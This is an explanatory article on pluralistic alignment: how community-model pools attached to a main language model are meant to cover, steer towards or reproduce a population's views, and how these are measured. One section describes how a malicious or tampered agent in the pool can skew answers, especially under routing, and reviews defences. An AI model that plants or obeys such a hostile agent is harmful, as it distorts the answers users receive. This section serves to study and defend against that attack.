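# Community agents for pluralistic feedback in language models, and how they handle cultures absent from training

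## What are the three kinds of pluralism, and how is each measured?

Pluralistic alignment is the area of artificial intelligence research that studies how language models should answer questions on which people disagree. A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to continue a piece of writing, and chat assistants are language models with further training. One family of designs pairs a main language model with a pool of community agents. Each agent represents a community, meaning a group with recognisable shared views or norms, such as people who share a political leaning, a country or a continent. Some agents are community models, which are language models that developers have fine-tuned on one community's texts. Others are ordinary models instructed to play a role. The main model, usually a larger one, reads the agents' comments and writes the final answer.

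Researchers use the word "pluralism" for three different things. A language model's answer can present the whole range of reasonable views, adopt one view that the user has asked for, or reproduce the proportions in which some population holds each view. These goals often require different answers to the same question, so a system that does well at one may do badly at another.

Divorce is a good example for comparing the three kinds of pluralism. In Pew Research Center's *In 25-Country Survey, Americans Especially Likely To View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad* (2026), 65% of adults in India call divorce morally unacceptable, as do 55% in Nigeria, 23% in the United States and 4% in Sweden. (Respondents could also answer that divorce is acceptable or not a moral issue.) The average of those four shares is about 37%, which describes none of the four countries well.

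In pretraining, a chat model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues that training on a smaller, more selective set, such as instructions paired with good responses. Developers then usually add reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rank the model's answers, a separate reward model learns to predict the rankings, and further training pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, point out that these annotators' judgements become the procedure's "human preferences", although a project manager or client often chooses which values to favour.

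Suppose a developer hired equal numbers of annotators from the four countries and asked them to choose between a reply that treats divorce as wrong and one that doesn't. If their choices matched the survey, about 37% would pick the first. The reward model would learn to score the second reply higher, and the finished chat model would tend to give that reply to everyone, including users in India, where most people consider divorce wrong.

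Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, trace this to an assumption implicit in preference training that a model should fit the "average" human preference, so that variation among people counts as noise. To test for the effect, they took 741 survey questions that both Americans and Japanese had answered, and compared the share of people choosing each option with the probability that models assigned to it, before and after alignment (fine-tuning, RLHF or both). They measured the difference with Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. Alignment increased Llama 2 13B's distance from both American answers (0.37 to 0.53) and Japanese answers (0.40 to 0.55). Gemma 7B changed by similar amounts. The two GPT-3 models were almost equally distant from American answers (0.40 and 0.42), though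 it is unclear whether the second is an aligned version of the first.

This result may partly reflect how widely each model spreads its probability. Aligned models put most of it on one or two options, while the unaligned models spread it out, and a spread-out guess is seldom very far from any distribution. Sorensen and colleagues tested this explanation by shuffling the answer labels, which preserves the spread but destroys the content. The distances generally went up, so spread explains only part of the result. They present their findings as initial support for a hypothesis, which seems right, and the models date from 2023 and 2024.

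*Modular Pluralism* (Feng, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) proposes leaving the main model unchanged and placing a pool of community models beside it, with a new one added whenever a gap is found. The communities' views stay separate until the system answers a question. The paper prefers this to retraining the main model on better data for two practical reasons. Many of the most popular models are proprietary, so outsiders cannot retrain them, and retraining a model each time somebody notices a missing community is very expensive.

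### Three definitions, and what each one costs

Sorensen and colleagues give each aim a definition precise enough to test. Take a query x and all the answers y that someone might give to it. An answer counts as correct if someone can verify it conclusively, or if an overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would agree with it. It counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree". Writing R for the set of reasonable query-answer pairs, the Overton window of x is

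W(x) = {y : (x, y) ∈ R}

"Overton window" is a political science term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. A model works in the Overton mode when its response to x covers everything in W(x) and nothing outside it.

For divorce, the window would presumably contain the views that it is wrong, that it is acceptable, and that it is not a moral issue. To decide what counts as a significant swath, Sorensen and colleagues suggest polling people and setting a minimum level of support. With a minimum of 5%, the view that divorce is wrong would be included for Germany, where 5% of adults hold it, but not for Sweden, where 4% do. A gap that small could easily be sampling error. Any threshold will produce cases like this, and the definition provides no way to settle them.

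This mode suits advice best. Language models often confidently give a single opinion, and there is evidence that this sways users. Presenting several views lets users weigh them. Sorensen and colleagues concede that a badly drawn window leads to false balance, in which a fringe claim gets as much space as a well-supported one. They suggest noting how much support each view has, but add that the models of 2024 struggled to do this.

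The steerable mode starts from an attribute a, which can be a value, a school of thought, or a group of people with a shared culture. A response is faithful to a if it is consistent with a or follows from it, and a model is steerable with respect to a set of attributes if it gives a faithful response for each of them. An ethical theory may permit only one answer to a dilemma, but a population rarely does because its members disagree. Sorensen and colleagues note that something like an Overton window may be necessary within such an attribute.

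People want to steer models to get writing help in a certain voice, build mental-health tools that reflect therapeutic values, or simulate participants in a debate. Somebody has to decide which attributes are off limits, which raises much the same difficulty as deciding which answers are reasonable. The other acknowledged problem is that steering by too broad an attribute leads the model to stereotype people. According to Pew Research Center, 93% of Muslims in Indonesia call abortion morally wrong, but only a third of Muslims in Israel do. An instruction to answer "as a Muslim" therefore has no single faithful answer, and any single answer the model gives is either made up or drawn from whichever country dominates its training text.

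In the distributional mode, the model should be well calibrated to a target population G, meaning that it is as likely to give the answer y to the prompt x as the members of G are. A model calibrated to Sweden would call divorce wrong in about 4 out of 100 responses. Researchers need this calibration to simulate a population or to try out a questionnaire before paying for fieldwork, but it is of little use to a person who wants advice.

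Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that a model that reproduces opinions proportionally will often give harmful ones if they are common. In Pew Research Center's data, 96% of Nigerian adults call homosexuality morally unacceptable, so a model calibrated to Nigeria would call it unacceptable almost every time. A designer could first filter the answers through a window of reasonableness, but the result would no longer be calibrated to Nigeria. The distributional mode also requires somebody to choose G, which is hard for a general assistant with users everywhere. Sorensen and colleagues note that the Overton and distributional modes may conflict within a single model. In the Swedish case, for example, an Overton answer mentions the objection to divorce every time or never, while a calibrated model has to raise it about one time in twenty-five.

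### Coverage: how much of the window is in the answer?

Feng and colleagues turned the three definitions into six tests, all in English. For the Overton mode they used Value Kaleidoscope, a collection of situations that lists the values relevant to each one and explains how they apply. For example, it lists free speech as a value relevant to shutting down the internet forum 4chan.

Value coverage is the percentage of the values listed for a situation that appear in a response. Feng and colleagues measured it across 3,132 situations with an entailment model, which classifies the relation between two pieces of text as entailment, contradiction or neither. For each listed value, they paired every sentence of the response with the value's explanation, and counted the value as covered if entailment was the most probable class for at least one sentence. They then averaged over the values of each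 situation, and then over the situations.

The resulting percentage depends heavily on the entailment model. When Feng and colleagues scored their own system, with ChatGPT as the main model, coverage was 29% under one entailment model and 55% under another. A claim that a system "covers 55% of values" therefore means very little on its own. Comparisons between systems are more reliable if they all use the same entailment model, and it helps if the ranking stays the same under a different one.

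Coverage has a second weakness, which has more to do with the idea than with the software. A response can raise its score by adding more and more views, and it loses nothing if some of them are views that nobody holds. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, therefore pair it with a measure of validity. Let H be the set of views that people actually support and O the set of views in the response. Then

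coverage = |O ∩ H| / |H| and validity = |O ∩ H| / |O|

If people support four views on divorce and a response lists six, three of which match, coverage is 75% and validity is 50%. The entailment test measures only coverage, so it cannot detect a model that pads its answers. Wu and Bodhwani also recommend removing duplicates, so that two paraphrases of one position do not count as two views.

Feng and colleagues also ran a different check, in which five people compared 100 pairs of responses and picked the one that better reflected pluralistic values. GPT-4 did the same for 600 pairs. The people agreed moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa (a statistic for agreement beyond chance) of 0.47. Human readers may well notice padding that an entailment model misses, but they may also just prefer longer answers.

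### Steering accuracy: did the model adopt the requested view?

Value Kaleidoscope is also used to test steering. The model receives a situation and one value, and decides whether someone who holds that value would support the action, oppose it, or could go either way. Feng and colleagues used 21,840 such pairs and measured how often the model's label matched the dataset's. They also reported balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for each label, so that a model can't score well by always giving the most common one.

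The other steering test uses OpinionQA, a dataset that Santurkar and colleagues published in 2023 from Pew's surveys of Americans. It breaks down their answers by party, ideology, religion, race, education, income, region and sex. The prompt assigns the model to a group, and the model scores a point on a question if its most probable option is the one the group chose most often.

Steering accuracy is a lenient measure because it doesn't penalize a model for overstating how much a group agrees. In Pew Research Center's 2025 survey, 58% of American women called viewing pornography morally wrong. A model steered towards women gets full credit whether it assigns that answer a probability of 51% or 100%. At 100%, it presents a divided group as unanimous, which is the flattening that Sorensen and colleagues warn about.

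Wu and Bodhwani propose a stricter test. Let D be some measure of the discrepancy between two distributions, P₀ the model's answers without steering, P₍g₎ its answers when steered towards group g, and H₍g₎ the answers of real members of g. They compute

Δ₍g₎ = D(P₀, H₍g₎) − D(P₍g₎, H₍g₎)

The result is positive only if steering has brought the model closer to the group. In Greece, 40% of men and 20% of women say that homosexuality is morally unacceptable. If a model gives this answer 30% of the time by default and 70% of the time when a user asks for the view of a Greek man, it has responded strongly to the word "man" and moved in the right direction, but too far. Its error has grown from 10 percentage points to 30, so with D as the plain difference in shares, Δ is −0.20.

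The same logic supports Wu and Bodhwani's recommendation to include control questions on which the groups hardly differ. A faithful model's answers to these questions should hardly change between groups. For example, 15% of Canada's Catholics and 16% of its Protestants call divorce morally unacceptable, so a model that shows a sharp split between them on that question is wrong.

### Jensen-Shannon distance: do the proportions match?

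The distributional mode needs a comparison between two whole distributions, the model's and the population's. Most of the work on these systems uses Jensen-Shannon distance, which builds on a more basic quantity, the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

KL(P‖M) = Σ P(y) log [P(y) / M(y)]

The sum runs over the answers y, and its value is 0 when P and M are the same. It becomes infinite if P gives some probability to an answer to which M gives none, which makes it awkward for survey data. The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing both distributions with their midpoint M = ½(P + Q):

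JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

The distance is the square root of the divergence. With base-2 logarithms it runs from 0 to 1.

On a question with two options, a model that is certain of the first has the distribution P = (1, 0), and a population that divides evenly has Q = (0.5, 0.5). Their midpoint is M = (0.75, 0.25). For the model, KL(P‖M) = log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 0.415. For the population, KL(Q‖M) = 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.75) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.25) ≈ 0.208. The mean of the two is about 0.311, and its square root is about 0.56.

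For comparison, if we group the answers to the divorce question into "morally unacceptable" and everything else, the distance between India (0.65, 0.35) and Sweden (0.04, 0.96) is about 0.58. So a model that is completely certain on an evenly divided question is about as wrong as a model that gives Sweden's answer when asked about India.

The result depends on the base of the logarithm. The evenly divided case comes out at 0.46 with natural logarithms instead of 0.56. Papers also differ in whether they report the divergence itself or its square root. Wu and Bodhwani ask researchers to state both choices. Feng and colleagues don't state the base, but their figures for one dataset point to natural logarithms.

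Scherrer and colleagues compiled MoralChoice, a set of moral scenarios with two possible actions each. Feng and colleagues set the target at (1, 0) for scenarios where almost everyone would prefer the same action, and at (0.5, 0.5) for those where the choice is hard. Without any pool, the aligned version of Gemma 7B scored 0.008 on the clear scenarios and 0.459 on the hard ones. If the score is computed with natural logarithms, a model that is certain every time would get almost exactly these results. Such a model is excellent on the clear scenarios and about as bad as possible on the hard ones. The average over both kinds of scenario, 0.23, hides the reason for the error.

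The MoralChoice targets are also stipulations, since nobody found the 50 to 50 split by polling a population. A low distance there means the model is uncertain where the researchers think it should be. That is a sensible goal, but it is some way from calibration to a population G.

GlobalOpinionQA comes closer to the definition. Durmus and colleagues assembled it in 2023 from cross-national opinion surveys, and it gives the distribution of answers for each country. It includes the divorce question, in nearly the same words that Pew used in 2025. Feng and colleagues sampled 28,763 questions, gave the model a country for each, and measured the distance between the model's probabilities and that country's answers. Some of the data comes from the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey that asks national samples the same questions about beliefs and values. Wu and Bodhwani also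 list WorldValuesBench, a benchmark also based on that survey, as a source for the answers of groups within countries.

The distance between a model's predictions and a group's answers can be small even when the model leaves out a minority view. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of a group that divides 70%, 20% and 10% over three answers, and a model that predicts 70%, 30% and 0%. Only 10% of the probability is misplaced, but the model gives no weight to a view that one person in ten holds. Researchers can obtain the model's predictions by reading its probabilities for the first word of its answer, sampling many answers and counting them, or asking it to estimate the percentages. Wu and Bodhwani warn against treating these methods as interchangeable, so distances obtained by different methods may not be comparable even when the formula is the same.

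### Whose judgements define success?

All of these measures need something to compare the model with, and choosing a kind of pluralism does not determine what that is. This is the main point of Wu and Bodhwani's survey, which covers work available up to October 2026. They separate the objective, which is what the model should do with disagreement, from the human reference, which is the people whose judgements determine whether it has succeeded. The reference can be a whole population, a country or region, or a subgroup such as the members of one religion or age group. A claim that a system "is pluralistic" can be tested only if it specifies both the objective and the reference.

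The different references connect arithmetically. If the groups do not overlap and together make up the population, the population's distribution is the weighted sum of the groups' distributions:

P(y | x) = Σ w₍g₎ P(y | x, g)

where w₍g₎ is the share of the population that belongs to g. But the sum does not run backwards. Greek men at 40% and Greek women at 20% give a national figure of 30%. A model that had the sexes the wrong way round, with men at 20% and women at 40%, would produce the same 30% and a perfect national score while being 20 points out for everybody. It follows that good agreement with a country is no evidence of good agreement with the communities inside it, and a pool whose agents stand for whole countries inherits that blind spot.

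Dividing respondents into finer groups leaves fewer people in each, and at some point the target is mostly sampling noise. The target also changes over time. In Pew's surveys, the share of Kenyans who called divorce morally unacceptable fell from 59% in 2013 to 30% in 2025. In India it rose from 53% to 65% over roughly the same period, largely because of a change among women. A model that reproduced the 2013 answers would now be wrong about both countries, but a benchmark that still used those answers would score it as fully correct.

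Some of the variation between countries may reflect survey methods rather than values. For the Pew report, Evans, Lesage and colleagues (2026) interviewed people by telephone in Sweden and face to face in India and Nigeria. They also used the phrase "morally wrong" in the United States and "morally unacceptable" elsewhere. Such differences can't plausibly explain the 61-point gap between India and Sweden, but they could matter when two models' scores differ by only three or four points. Wu and Bodhwani advise particular caution when a difference in performance is smaller than the uncertainty in the human figures.

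They also sorted the literature into a grid by objective and reference. Of the 70 works they collected, 29 stated both clearly enough to be included. Since a work can occupy several cells, these produced 38 entries, of which 18 are distributional, 16 steerable and 4 Overton. The inclusion rules are strict and the collection is not exhaustive, so the counts are only a rough guide. *Modular Pluralism* appears in two cells, steerable by subgroup and distributional by country, which correspond to its tests on OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA. It does not appear in the Overton row, despite its coverage test on Value Kaleidoscope.

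All four entries in that row use a population as a whole. Wu and Bodhwani found no eligible work that measures coverage against the views that people in a particular country or subgroup consider reasonable. The window W(x) has no term for the population, yet the German and Swedish figures on divorce give two different windows for the same x. To build the missing test, Wu and Bodhwani suggest asking several well-sampled groups the same contested question, collecting a range of candidate views, and recording which ones each group considers relevant or defensible.

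## How does a pool of community models produce an answer in each mode?

In the system that *Modular Pluralism* describes, a question q goes first to every community model in the pool. Each one writes a comment on it. With n community models, c₁ to cₙ, the comments are

mᵢ = cᵢ(q), for i = 1, …, n

The main model then uses the comments to answer. In Overton mode it summarises them all, in steerable mode it picks one and answers from it, and in distributional mode it responds to each one separately and the system averages the responses. The pool is the same in all three modes and has six members in most of the experiments.

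### Six versions of one small model

All six community models start as copies of Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open chat model with 7 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. (The paper's main text gives version 0.2 and its appendix gives 0.1.) Ordinary fine-tuning changes all of a model's parameters, so six communities would require storing six full-sized models. The pool's developers instead used low-rank adaptation, a method that needs less storage, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) proposed in *LoRA*.

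Most of a language model's parameters sit in large tables of numbers, the weight matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix W₀ alone and learns a correction to it:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ is a d × d matrix, then B is d × r and A is r × d, with r much smaller than d. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers. With r = 8, B and A together hold 65,536 numbers, which is 256 times fewer. B starts at zero, so the adapted model begins as an exact copy of the original.

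A full copy of GPT-3 takes up 350 GB of storage, but Hu and colleagues needed only about 35 MB for one set of corrections, so a hundred adapted versions would fit in 354 GB instead of 35 TB. A developer can add BA into W₀ beforehand, which makes the adapted model as fast as the original but makes it hard to run several communities together in one batch. Keeping the corrections separate allows such batches but slows the model down somewhat.

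The texts for the six communities come from Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*. They sorted news articles into left, centre and right using ratings of each outlet's political leaning from the company AllSides. For social media, they used existing lists of left-leaning and right-leaning subreddits (Reddit's topic forums). The social media "centre" consists of subreddits that aren't about politics, so that community model learned from people discussing other topics rather than from political moderates. They also removed text that a classifier flagged as potentially hateful.

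During fine-tuning, the models make a single pass through these texts, learning to predict the next word. Fine-tuning doesn't include examples of community members answering questions. The right-leaning news model therefore extrapolates its comments from articles in right-leaning outlets, and they may not match what the outlets' readers would say.

It is also unclear how much this training changes a model's views. Feng, Park and colleagues further trained two older models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on the same texts and measured their political leanings with the political compass test, a questionnaire of 62 statements that gives a social and an economic score, each from −10 to 10. The models generally shifted toward the political leaning of the text they were trained on. The largest shift they highlight is RoBERTa's after training on left-leaning Reddit, from 2.97 to −3.03 on the social axis. Most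 shifts were much smaller, and training on news changed RoBERTa's social score by only 0.64 on average. Training for longer on more text did not move its scores to the extremes either. These results may not apply to Mistral, but they are a reason to check whether a community model reflects its community's views before relying on it.

The comments printed in *Modular Pluralism* suggest that the differences between community models can be modest. On putting an injured animal out of its misery, the comments from all six models accept it in at least some circumstances and differ mostly in emphasis, though some agreement is natural because the question isn't very partisan. On taking down the forum 4chan, one comment stresses the owners' right to decide and another says that a shutdown would violate free speech, but several others discuss both sides, much as an ordinary chat model would.

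### One question in three modes

Suppose a city is deciding whether to close its centre to private cars. Its pool has three community models, for people who live in the centre (30% of the population), in the suburbs (30%) and in the surrounding villages (40%). The centre model generates a comment that the streets would be safer and the air cleaner. The suburban model's comment is in favour of the plan, provided that buses run more often. The village model's comment is against it, because there are hardly any buses and people have to drive to the hospital.

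In the Overton mode, the main model receives the question and all the comments together:

response = LLM(q | m₁, …, mₙ)

A good response would mention the safer streets and cleaner air, the demand for more buses, and the villagers who would have trouble getting to the hospital. The system instructs the main model to "comment on a given situation with the help of the following passages." It doesn't require the model to use every passage or to say which community holds which view. For instance, the printed answer about 4chan combines free speech, the discretion of private platforms, and the danger of driving users elsewhere in one paragraph, without attributing any of these points to a community.

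This mode only requires the main model to read and write text, so it works with any commercial chat service. However, it depends on the main model summarising well. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes this extra summarising step as a limitation, and trains a single small model to present several views by itself.

The steerable mode adds an attribute a, such as a value or a group, and has two steps:

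m = select(m₁, …, mₙ | LLM, q, a)

response = LLM(q | m, a)

The system first asks the main model which comment best reflects the attribute. If a user of the city's system wants a villager's view, the main model should pick the third comment and answer that closing the centre would be hard on people who have no other way to get there. The other two comments have no further effect. This mode also needs only text.

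The selection depends on what the main model associates with the attribute. If the user asks for an older resident's view, the main model might choose the villages' comment because it associates age with hospitals, even if most of the city's older residents live in the suburbs and like the plan. The request would change the answer, but the answer would still be wrong about older residents.

In the tests of this mode that used American survey questions, the prompt included both the selected comment and an instruction specifying which group the main model belonged to. Some of the steering therefore came from that instruction, which doesn't require a pool of community models.

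### Averaging, and what the probabilities mean

In the distributional mode, the main model answers once for each comment, without seeing the others. Each time, the system records the probabilities that the main model assigns to the possible answers. It then takes a weighted average:

dᵢ = LLM(q | mᵢ)

d = Σ wᵢdᵢ

The weights wᵢ add up to 1 and represent each community's share of the population. Suppose that the main model gives "yes, close the centre" a probability of 0.7 after reading the centre's comment, 0.6 after the suburban one and 0.4 after the villages' one. The result is

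d(yes) = 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.55

and d(no) is 0.45. If the city polled its residents and 55% said yes, the system would be perfectly calibrated on this question.

But the 0.4 for the villages is the main model's probability after reading one comment, and nothing in the procedure ties it to the share of villagers who would say yes. Aligned chat models tend to put nearly all their probability on one option. If the main model treated the first two comments as a definite yes and the third as a definite no, the three probabilities would be 1, 1 and 0, and the result would be 0.6. This is close to 0.55 only by luck, because the system has added up the weights of the communities it read as a yes and lost the disagreement within each community.

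Averaging also makes the result less certain, whatever the comments contain. Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability, and the entropy of an average is at least as high as the average of the entropies:

H(Σ wᵢdᵢ) ≥ Σ wᵢH(dᵢ)

When the aligned version of ChatGPT answered the American survey questions, its entropy was 0.40 without a pool and 0.71 with one. As in the comparison with American and Japanese answers, a wider spread alone can reduce the distance. *Modular Pluralism* argues that the system doesn't rely on this shortcut, because entropy barely changed for the unaligned version (1.07 without the pool and 1.06 with it). That argument is reasonable for unaligned models, but part of the gain for aligned ones may still come only from added uncertainty.

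The designer chooses the weights. *Modular Pluralism* suggests population shares, such as the proportions of registered Democrats, Republicans and independents, but its experiments use equal weights by default. In the city example, equal weights would change the result only slightly, from 0.55 to 0.57. The choice would matter a great deal if one community were much larger than the others and disagreed with them. For questions about a particular country, the prompt describes the main model as being from that country, so with equal weights the country affects the result only through the prompt's effect on the model.

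This mode also needs more access to the main model. The paper describes its main models as black boxes, meaning that developers can't see or change their parameters, but it assumes that developers can read the probabilities of the next token (a word or part of a word). Commercial services differ in whether they provide these probabilities. *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, a page of Anthropic's Chinese-language documentation, says that the field for them is always empty in the compatibility layer that lets developers call Claude through OpenAI's software. A post on OpenAI's user forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message saying that OpenAI's reasoning models don't support them. In another post, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a different user reports getting them from GPT-5.1 with reasoning switched off.

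If token probabilities are unavailable, a developer can sample answers repeatedly and count them. With 100 independent samples for each of the city's three comments, the estimate of 0.55 would have a standard error of about 0.03. That is accurate enough for most purposes, but it takes 300 calls to the main model instead of three.

### Routing to a single community

A simpler design sends each question to only one community model. *Modular Pluralism* uses this design as a baseline and calls it "mixture of experts". The main model reads a short description of each community model and picks the most suitable one. That model writes a comment, which the main model uses to answer the question. *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (2025), which reran the official code, describes a variant in which the community model's reply can also go straight to the user.

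Routing resembles the steerable mode in that both base the answer on one comment, but a router chooses the community model before any comments are written. The model's description can show that it represents the villages, but not whether it will write something useful about cars. The steerable mode generates six comments first and then chooses among them, so it can pick a suitable comment from an unexpected community, or an unsuitable one that only sounds right.

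Routing is a poor fit for the other two modes. If a user asks whether the city should close its centre, the router must choose one community although the question concerns all of them. If it picks the centre's community, the main model never receives the villagers' objection and can mention it only if it generates the objection independently. A router could restore the proportions across many answers by choosing communities at random according to their population shares, but each answer would still start from one community's view.

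### How much of a comment reaches the answer?

The Overton mode only works if the main model uses the community models' comments. When the two disagree, the main model may rely on its own training instead. *Modular Pluralism* tested this with an entailment model, counting a comment as reflected if at least one sentence of the final answer followed from it. On average, 51.2% of comments were reflected. Sentences that did not follow from any comment made up 33.8% of the answers.

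Half is not very much for a test this easy to pass. A comment may contain six or seven points, but it counts as reflected if a single sentence in the answer follows from it. If all three communities in the city mention traffic, an answer with one sentence about traffic could count as reflecting all of them, even if it leaves out the hospital. But entailment models miss some paraphrases, so the answers may have used some of the comments that failed. The choice of entailment model greatly affected the same system's value coverage, and it could well affect this result too.

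An average of 51.2% means that a community's comment leaves no detectable trace in about half of the answers. If the six comments had independent and equal chances of appearing, a typical answer would include about three of them, and fewer than 2% of answers would include all six. These estimates are rough, because the comments overlap and share limited space, so their chances can't really be independent. Overlap helps views that several communities share, since any of their comments can convey them. A view that only one agent raises depends on that agent's comment, and a community that the main model already neglects is likely to have such views.

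There is some evidence against this worry. Comments from the social media models passed more often than those from the news models (57.7% against 44.7%), and the paper suggests this is because views on social media are more unusual. If so, being unusual may help a comment pass. But the test didn't examine that explanation directly, and Reddit comments may differ from news comments in other ways, such as how plainly they state an opinion. There was no significant bias against left, centre or right.

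The 33.8% of sentences that came from the main model can improve the answer. In the example of the injured animal, none of the six comments included the view that humans have no right to end an animal's life. The main model added it, which made the answer more pluralistic than the pool. Stronger main models covered more of the comments and also added more material, but a reader cannot tell these additions from the communities' contributions. If the main model adds a sentence about what villagers think, the sentence may repeat a stereotype from its training data, and the presence of a village agent in the pool could make it look better supported than it is.

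In the steerable mode, a community in the pool has no effect on the answer unless the main model selects its comment. In the distributional mode, the community always gets its weight, but the main model may still ignore what the comment says. Suppose the main model favours closing city centres with a default probability of 0.8, and the villages' comment doesn't change that probability. The villages' weight of 0.4 then supports the opposite of their view, and the city's result rises from 0.55 to 0.71. The faithfulness test doesn't measure this failure because it is applied to sentences, not probabilities.

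### What the pool costs

*Modular Pluralism* estimates the extra computation by comparing model sizes. Its six community models have 7 billion parameters each, or 42 billion in total. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4, so the paper uses Llama 3 405B as a stand-in, which gives 42/405, or about 10.4%. For the steerable mode it gives 7/405, or 1.7%, on the grounds that only the best-fitting community model has to run. But in the procedure the paper describes, all the community models write a comment before the main model chooses among them. The 1.7% figure better fits routing, where only the selected community model runs.

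The percentage also depends on the main model being very large. For Llama 2 13B, one of the two main models in the paper's principal experiments, the same calculation shows that the pool adds 42/13, or about 323%.

Parameter counts leave out the additional work for the main model. Each comment can be up to 512 tokens long, so in the Overton mode the main model may have to read about 3,000 extra tokens. The other modes require it to run more than once per question:

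| Procedure | Community models that run | Runs of the main model | Access to the main model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, no pool | 0 | 1 | Text |
| Routing | 1 | 2 (choose, answer) | Text |
| Overton | 6 | 1 | Text |
| Steerable | 6 | 2 (select, answer) | Text |
| Distributional | 6 | 6 (once per comment) | Token probabilities |

The distributional mode therefore takes much more compute than the 10.4% figure suggests, because the largest model in the system has to process the question six times. Each run is short, since the system needs only the probabilities for the answer options. A researcher simulating a survey overnight may not mind the extra time, but in a live conversation the user also has to wait for the community models to finish before the main model can start.

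### A badly chosen or malicious pool

Whoever chooses the pool has a large influence on the answers, even if every community model is accurate. Suppose the city's designers use equal weights and add a second model for people who live in the centre, perhaps because that community has written the most online. The probability of "yes" rises from 0.57 to 0.60, although no resident's opinion has changed. In the Overton mode, the same addition gives the main model two comments in favour of cleaner air and still only one about the hospital. *Modular Pluralism* warns that an unbalanced or badly designed pool could reinforce stereotypes or introduce new biases, and that a hateful fringe group could train a community model and ask for representation like any other group.

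The damage that one bad agent can do depends on the mode. With weights, replacing community i's model with one that always pushes the main model towards a particular answer can change that answer's probability by at most wᵢ. In the city, a hostile model for the villages could move the result from 0.55 to anywhere between 0.39 and 0.79. In a pool of six with equal weights, one agent could move it by at most 17 percentage points. The steerable mode has no such limit, because if the main model selects the bad comment, the whole answer may follow from it.

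Experiments on other tasks show a similar pattern. In *Among Us*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) added a malicious sixth model, trained for example to prefer wrong answers, to five fine-tuned copies of a 7-billion-parameter model. They tested several ways of combining the models on ten datasets. Routing suffered most, with average scores falling by as much as 22% for one router and 35% for another. When the models exchanged text, the worst average drops were 5% and 7%. Averaging the models' next-token scores led to no drop on average, because each model contributes only a small part of the result.

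These datasets cover reasoning, knowledge, safety, coding and following instructions, so the figures don't measure how much a malicious agent would distort answers about values. The averaging is also slightly different, since it combines the agents' own scores rather than a main model's reactions to their comments. Still, the order makes sense because, as in the city, a router that picks the wrong model has no other model to rely on.

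Yang and colleagues also tested defences, which restored the systems to about 95% of their original performance on average. In the most effective ones, an outside model scored each agent's first answer and switched off the lowest-scoring agents. This works for arithmetic because whether an answer is correct doesn't depend on who gives it. On a contested question, an agent might score low because someone has tampered with it or because its community holds a view unfamiliar to the outside model. If the outside model can't distinguish these cases, it would remove some of the communities that the pool was supposed to include.

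## Do community models do better than one well-prompted model?

A pool of community models takes extra computation, and somebody has to build and maintain it, so it is only worth having if it does better than the main model alone. The main model can be plain, receiving only the question, or prompted, with an added instruction such as to cover diverse perspectives or speak for a particular group. The comparison with the prompted model matters more because adding a sentence to a prompt takes almost no extra work or computation.

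The published results are mixed. In *Modular Pluralism*, the pool of community models beat both versions on most tests. *VITAL* (Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on health questions. The pool lost most of the Overton and steerable tests, often by a wide margin, but still did fairly well in the distributional mode.

### The results from 2024

The principal experiments in *Modular Pluralism* used Llama 2 13B and ChatGPT (the model gpt-3.5-turbo), which are far weaker than current models. For the aligned version of ChatGPT, the results were:

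| Test | Plain | Prompted | Routing | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering by value, three labels (accuracy) | 60.0% | 65.9% | 45.5% | 73.0% |
| Steering by value, two labels (accuracy) | 84.0% | 85.1% | 69.0% | 85.5% |
| Steering by group, OpinionQA (accuracy) | 53.1% | 48.9% | 46.0% | 56.4% |
| Matching a country, GlobalOpinionQA (distance, lower is better) | 0.435 | 0.390 | 0.418 | 0.316 |

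The pool of community models came first in every comparison, but the paper mostly reports relative gains, which make the differences seem larger. On OpinionQA, it reports an average relative improvement of 8.9% over the strongest baseline. For ChatGPT, the improvement is 3.3 percentage points, and the system still misses the group's most common answer on more than 40% of questions.

In the two rows on steering by value, the pool barely improved on prompting alone when ChatGPT only had to decide whether someone who holds a value would support or oppose an action. The pool helped when "either" was also a possible label. Community comments often discuss both sides of a question, which may have made "either" easier to recognise.

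Llama 2 13B improved much more. It scored 21.0% plain, 27.9% prompted, and 52.2% with the pool. Random guessing among three labels would score about 33%, so the model was hardly doing the task without the pool. Part of the gain probably comes from better basic competence, which has little to do with pluralism.

The baselines were also weaker than they could have been. According to the paper's appendix, only the prompted model and the pool received the sentence naming the group or country, so the plain model apparently answered without being told whom to represent. The prompted model was also told to reflect "diverse values and perspectives", which is unhelpful when the task is to speak for one group. This may be why prompting lowered ChatGPT's accuracy on OpinionQA. The paper has no baseline with a well-prompted model, which would get the group's name without that general instruction.

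In the Overton mode, aligned ChatGPT with the pool covered 29.0% of the values listed for each situation. For Llama 2 13B, the paper reports 15.0% in one table and 29.4% in another. The lower figure is probably a copying error, since all five scores in its column match those of Llama 2 7B. If the higher figure is right, the pool raised coverage from 17.1% to 29.4%, a relative increase of 72%. With Llama 2 7B, coverage fell slightly, from 16.8% to 15.0%. The best result with the standard pool was 38.8%, for Llama 3 8B.

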